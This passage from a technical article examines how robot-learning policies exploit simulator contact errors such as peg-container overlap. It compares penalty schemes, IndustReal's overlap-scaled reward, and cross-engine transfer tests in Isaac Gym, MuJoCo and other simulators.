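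*Midas* (2022) compared Bullet with its own simulator, which prevents intersections altogether. In many of the successful insertions by a policy trained in Bullet, the peg visibly overlapped the container. The policy trained in Midas learned faster, reaching over 90% success after about 20 training iterations, compared with about 75% in Bullet.

### What to do with a flagged episode

Once a check has flagged an episode, the designer can end it, penalise it, give it less weight or leave it out of training. These choices affect the policy differently. Many reinforcement-learning methods compare each episode's return with the return they expected, and they reinforce whatever did better. Suppose ordinary behaviour earns 100 points, which is also the expected return, and an exploit earns 300:

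| Response | Return used in training | Compared with expectation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | +200 |
| End the episode halfway | 150 | +50 |
| Leave it out | none | 0 |
| Multiply the return by 0.24 | 72 | −28 |
| End it halfway and subtract 100 | 50 | −50 |

Ending the episode may therefore not be enough, because the policy keeps the reward it earned before the check. Leaving the episode out of training avoids reinforcing the exploit but doesn't discourage it.

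Negative rewards can reverse the effect. If the robot loses a point at every step until it finishes its task, it loses fewer points by triggering the check early. Multiplying a return of −100 by 0.24 raises it to −24, so deep overlap would improve the score.

The best-documented use of such a check is in robotic assembly. Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *IndustReal*, trained a simulated Franka arm in Isaac Gym to insert pegs into holes with only 0.5 to 0.6 mm of clearance. They warn that an agent can exploit inaccurate collision physics to maximise its reward. For each episode, their program samples 1,000 points on or inside the peg and finds the greatest depth d by which any of them enters the material around the hole. It ignores the episode's return if d exceeds 1 mm. Otherwise, it multiplies the return by

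$$1 - \tanh\!\left(\frac{d}{\epsilon_d}\right),$$

where ε_d sets how quickly the weight falls. If ε_d were 1 mm, an overlap of 0.5 mm would reduce the return to 54% and an overlap of 1 mm to 24%. NVIDIA's *Transferring Industrial Robot Assembly Tasks from Simulation to Reality* describes the method as telling the robot when the simulation is reliable. NVIDIA also released the code, which is the overlap-scaled reward in its collection of training tasks mentioned earlier.

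Tang and colleagues compared the full method with three alternatives, testing the policies in simulation with five random seeds and 1,000 trials per seed:

| Training method | Successful insertions |
|---|---|
| Ignore overlap | At most 40% |
| Only discard episodes above 1 mm | At most 40% |
| Only reduce the weight as overlap grows | At most 40% |
| Discard and reduce | 84.9% to 87.6% |

These figures hold whether every success is counted or only those with less than 0.5 mm of overlap, so policies trained with the full method rarely needed overlap to succeed. It is less clear that the method removed an exploit that had been raising the success rate. The ordinary policy's success rate stayed at or below 40% even when every insertion counted, and it should have been high if the policy had been succeeding by pushing the peg through the material. This suggests that overlap mainly made the task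 harder to learn. It is also unclear why neither half of the method helped on its own.

In 600 trials on a real robot, the complete system succeeded 83% to 99% of the time, depending on the task. Tang and colleagues achieved this without randomising the physics, but they also used a new reward, a training curriculum and a method for correcting steady errors in the arm's position, so the hardware results can't show how much the overlap check contributed.

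### Running the policy in another engine

Testing a policy in a second simulator can expose errors that changing the timestep or iteration count would not fix. Researchers often train in Isaac Gym or Isaac Lab, then run the policy unchanged in MuJoCo before trying it on hardware. *RL from Physical Feedback* (2025) uses this sequence for a humanoid because earlier work found MuJoCo's dynamics closer to the real robot's. However, MuJoCo was the least accurate of three engines at simulating tossed cubes, so it isn't a general standard.

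The measured losses vary enormously. Lei and colleagues, whose multi-engine training appears in the previous section, also tested policies trained in a single engine. This table shows how often each policy successfully imitated the recorded movements, without randomised parameters:

| Trained in | Isaac Gym | Isaac Sim | Genesis | MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym | 100% | 32.1% | 22.9% | 50.0% |
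| Isaac Sim | 14.3% | 95.7% | 60.0% | 3.6% |
| Genesis | 4.3% | 72.1% | 100% | 12.1% |

Exploitation probably doesn't explain most of these losses, since policies also transferred badly between Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim, which both use PhysX. How well a policy appears to transfer also depends on the measure. The Isaac Gym policy failed most attempts in Genesis, yet its average global position error was smaller there (105 mm) than in Isaac Gym (140 mm), possibly because failed attempts ended before large errors could build up.

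Other policies transferred well. *GLoRI* (2026) trained a humanoid in Isaac Gym to carry objects and do household tasks. In MuJoCo, the unchanged policy completed 97.0% of the motions it had trained on, with an average position error of 4.2 cm, and 93.9% of new ones, with an average error of 7.5 cm. Both sets of results come from MuJoCo, so the difference between them reflects the new motions more than the change of engine.

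*UniLab* (2026) trained policies in each of two engines, MuJoCoUni and MotrixSim, and ran each policy in both for 100 episodes. Policies for walking, dancing and a wall flip succeeded every time in either engine, but those for a shuttle run did noticeably worse in the engine they weren't trained in. Testing in both directions is more informative because an ordinary mismatch between engines tends to hurt both sets of policies. If only the policies from one engine fail in the other, they may rely on something specific to the engine they were trained in.

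The second engine also has to lack the suspected error. *∇Mimic* (2026) trained a humanoid to follow 40 recorded motions in NablaEngine, then tested it in MuJoCo Warp, where it never fell. But NablaEngine computes MuJoCo's dynamics, so this test checks the implementation more than the contact model. The hardware trials are better evidence. Two policies from earlier versions of the method each completed seven trials on a real Unitree G1 without falling.

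Changing several things at once makes the result hard to interpret. Abuelsamen describes two-handed grasps that succeeded 54% of the time in Isaac Gym but half as often in MuJoCo, where the hands sank more than a centimetre into the objects. The MuJoCo test also used less friction, which could explain some of the drop.

A reference controller can help to separate these effects. If A is the training engine and B the second one, the useful quantity is

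$$\bigl(S_A - S_B\bigr)_{\text{learned}} - \bigl(S_A - S_B\bigr)_{\text{reference}} ,$$

where the reference is a hand-written controller for the same task. An ordinary mismatch should lower both scores, and a much larger fall for the learned controller suggests exploitation or brittleness. The reference can't be so robust, however, that the choice of engine hardly affects it.

Some teams train again in the second engine instead of only testing there. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) transferred behaviour learned in Isaac Lab by training a new policy in MuJoCo to imitate it. The MuJoCo model included the robot's closed loops, and the team had validated it against hardware. A movement that depends on an Isaac Lab error would have to work under MuJoCo's physics, although the new policy could also learn to exploit errors in MuJoCo.

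### Whether the optimiser moves to another error

One objection to all these checks is that an optimiser penalised for one visible error will exploit another. Suppose the simulator's error for each of 1,000 equally good gaits is the sum of four independent errors of equal size, with a combined standard deviation of 0.05 m/s. By the selection argument in the first section, the winning gait is overrated by 0.16 m/s. Eliminating one of the four errors only reduces this to 0.14 m/s.

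Removing an error helps much more when that error dominates. If one error accounts for 80% of the variance, removing it cuts the overstatement to 0.07 m/s. A designer therefore gains most by finding the largest error first, and some errors are too small to be worth checking for.

A penalty is also weaker than correcting the physics, because the policy can stay just below the threshold or find a movement that the check measures badly. Frizza's gripper is a small example of why the physics should be fixed before the rewards are adjusted. He spent a long time adjusting rewards to make the arm lift a cube, but the policy learned best with the original rewards after he fixed the contact model and reduced the arm's jitter.

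Abuelsamen argues that a quantity a policy optimises can't also be used to judge it, and recommends measuring penetration with code that affects neither the reward nor when episodes end. The same reasoning applies to other checks, so a designer could penalise penetration during training and keep the energy balance check and a second simulator for the final test.

A test stops being independent once designers use it to select policies. If they train ten equally good policies and keep the one with the highest MuJoCo score, that score will be too high by about 1.5 standard deviations of MuJoCo's error, on average. To estimate how well the chosen policy performs, they would need a third simulator or the robot itself.
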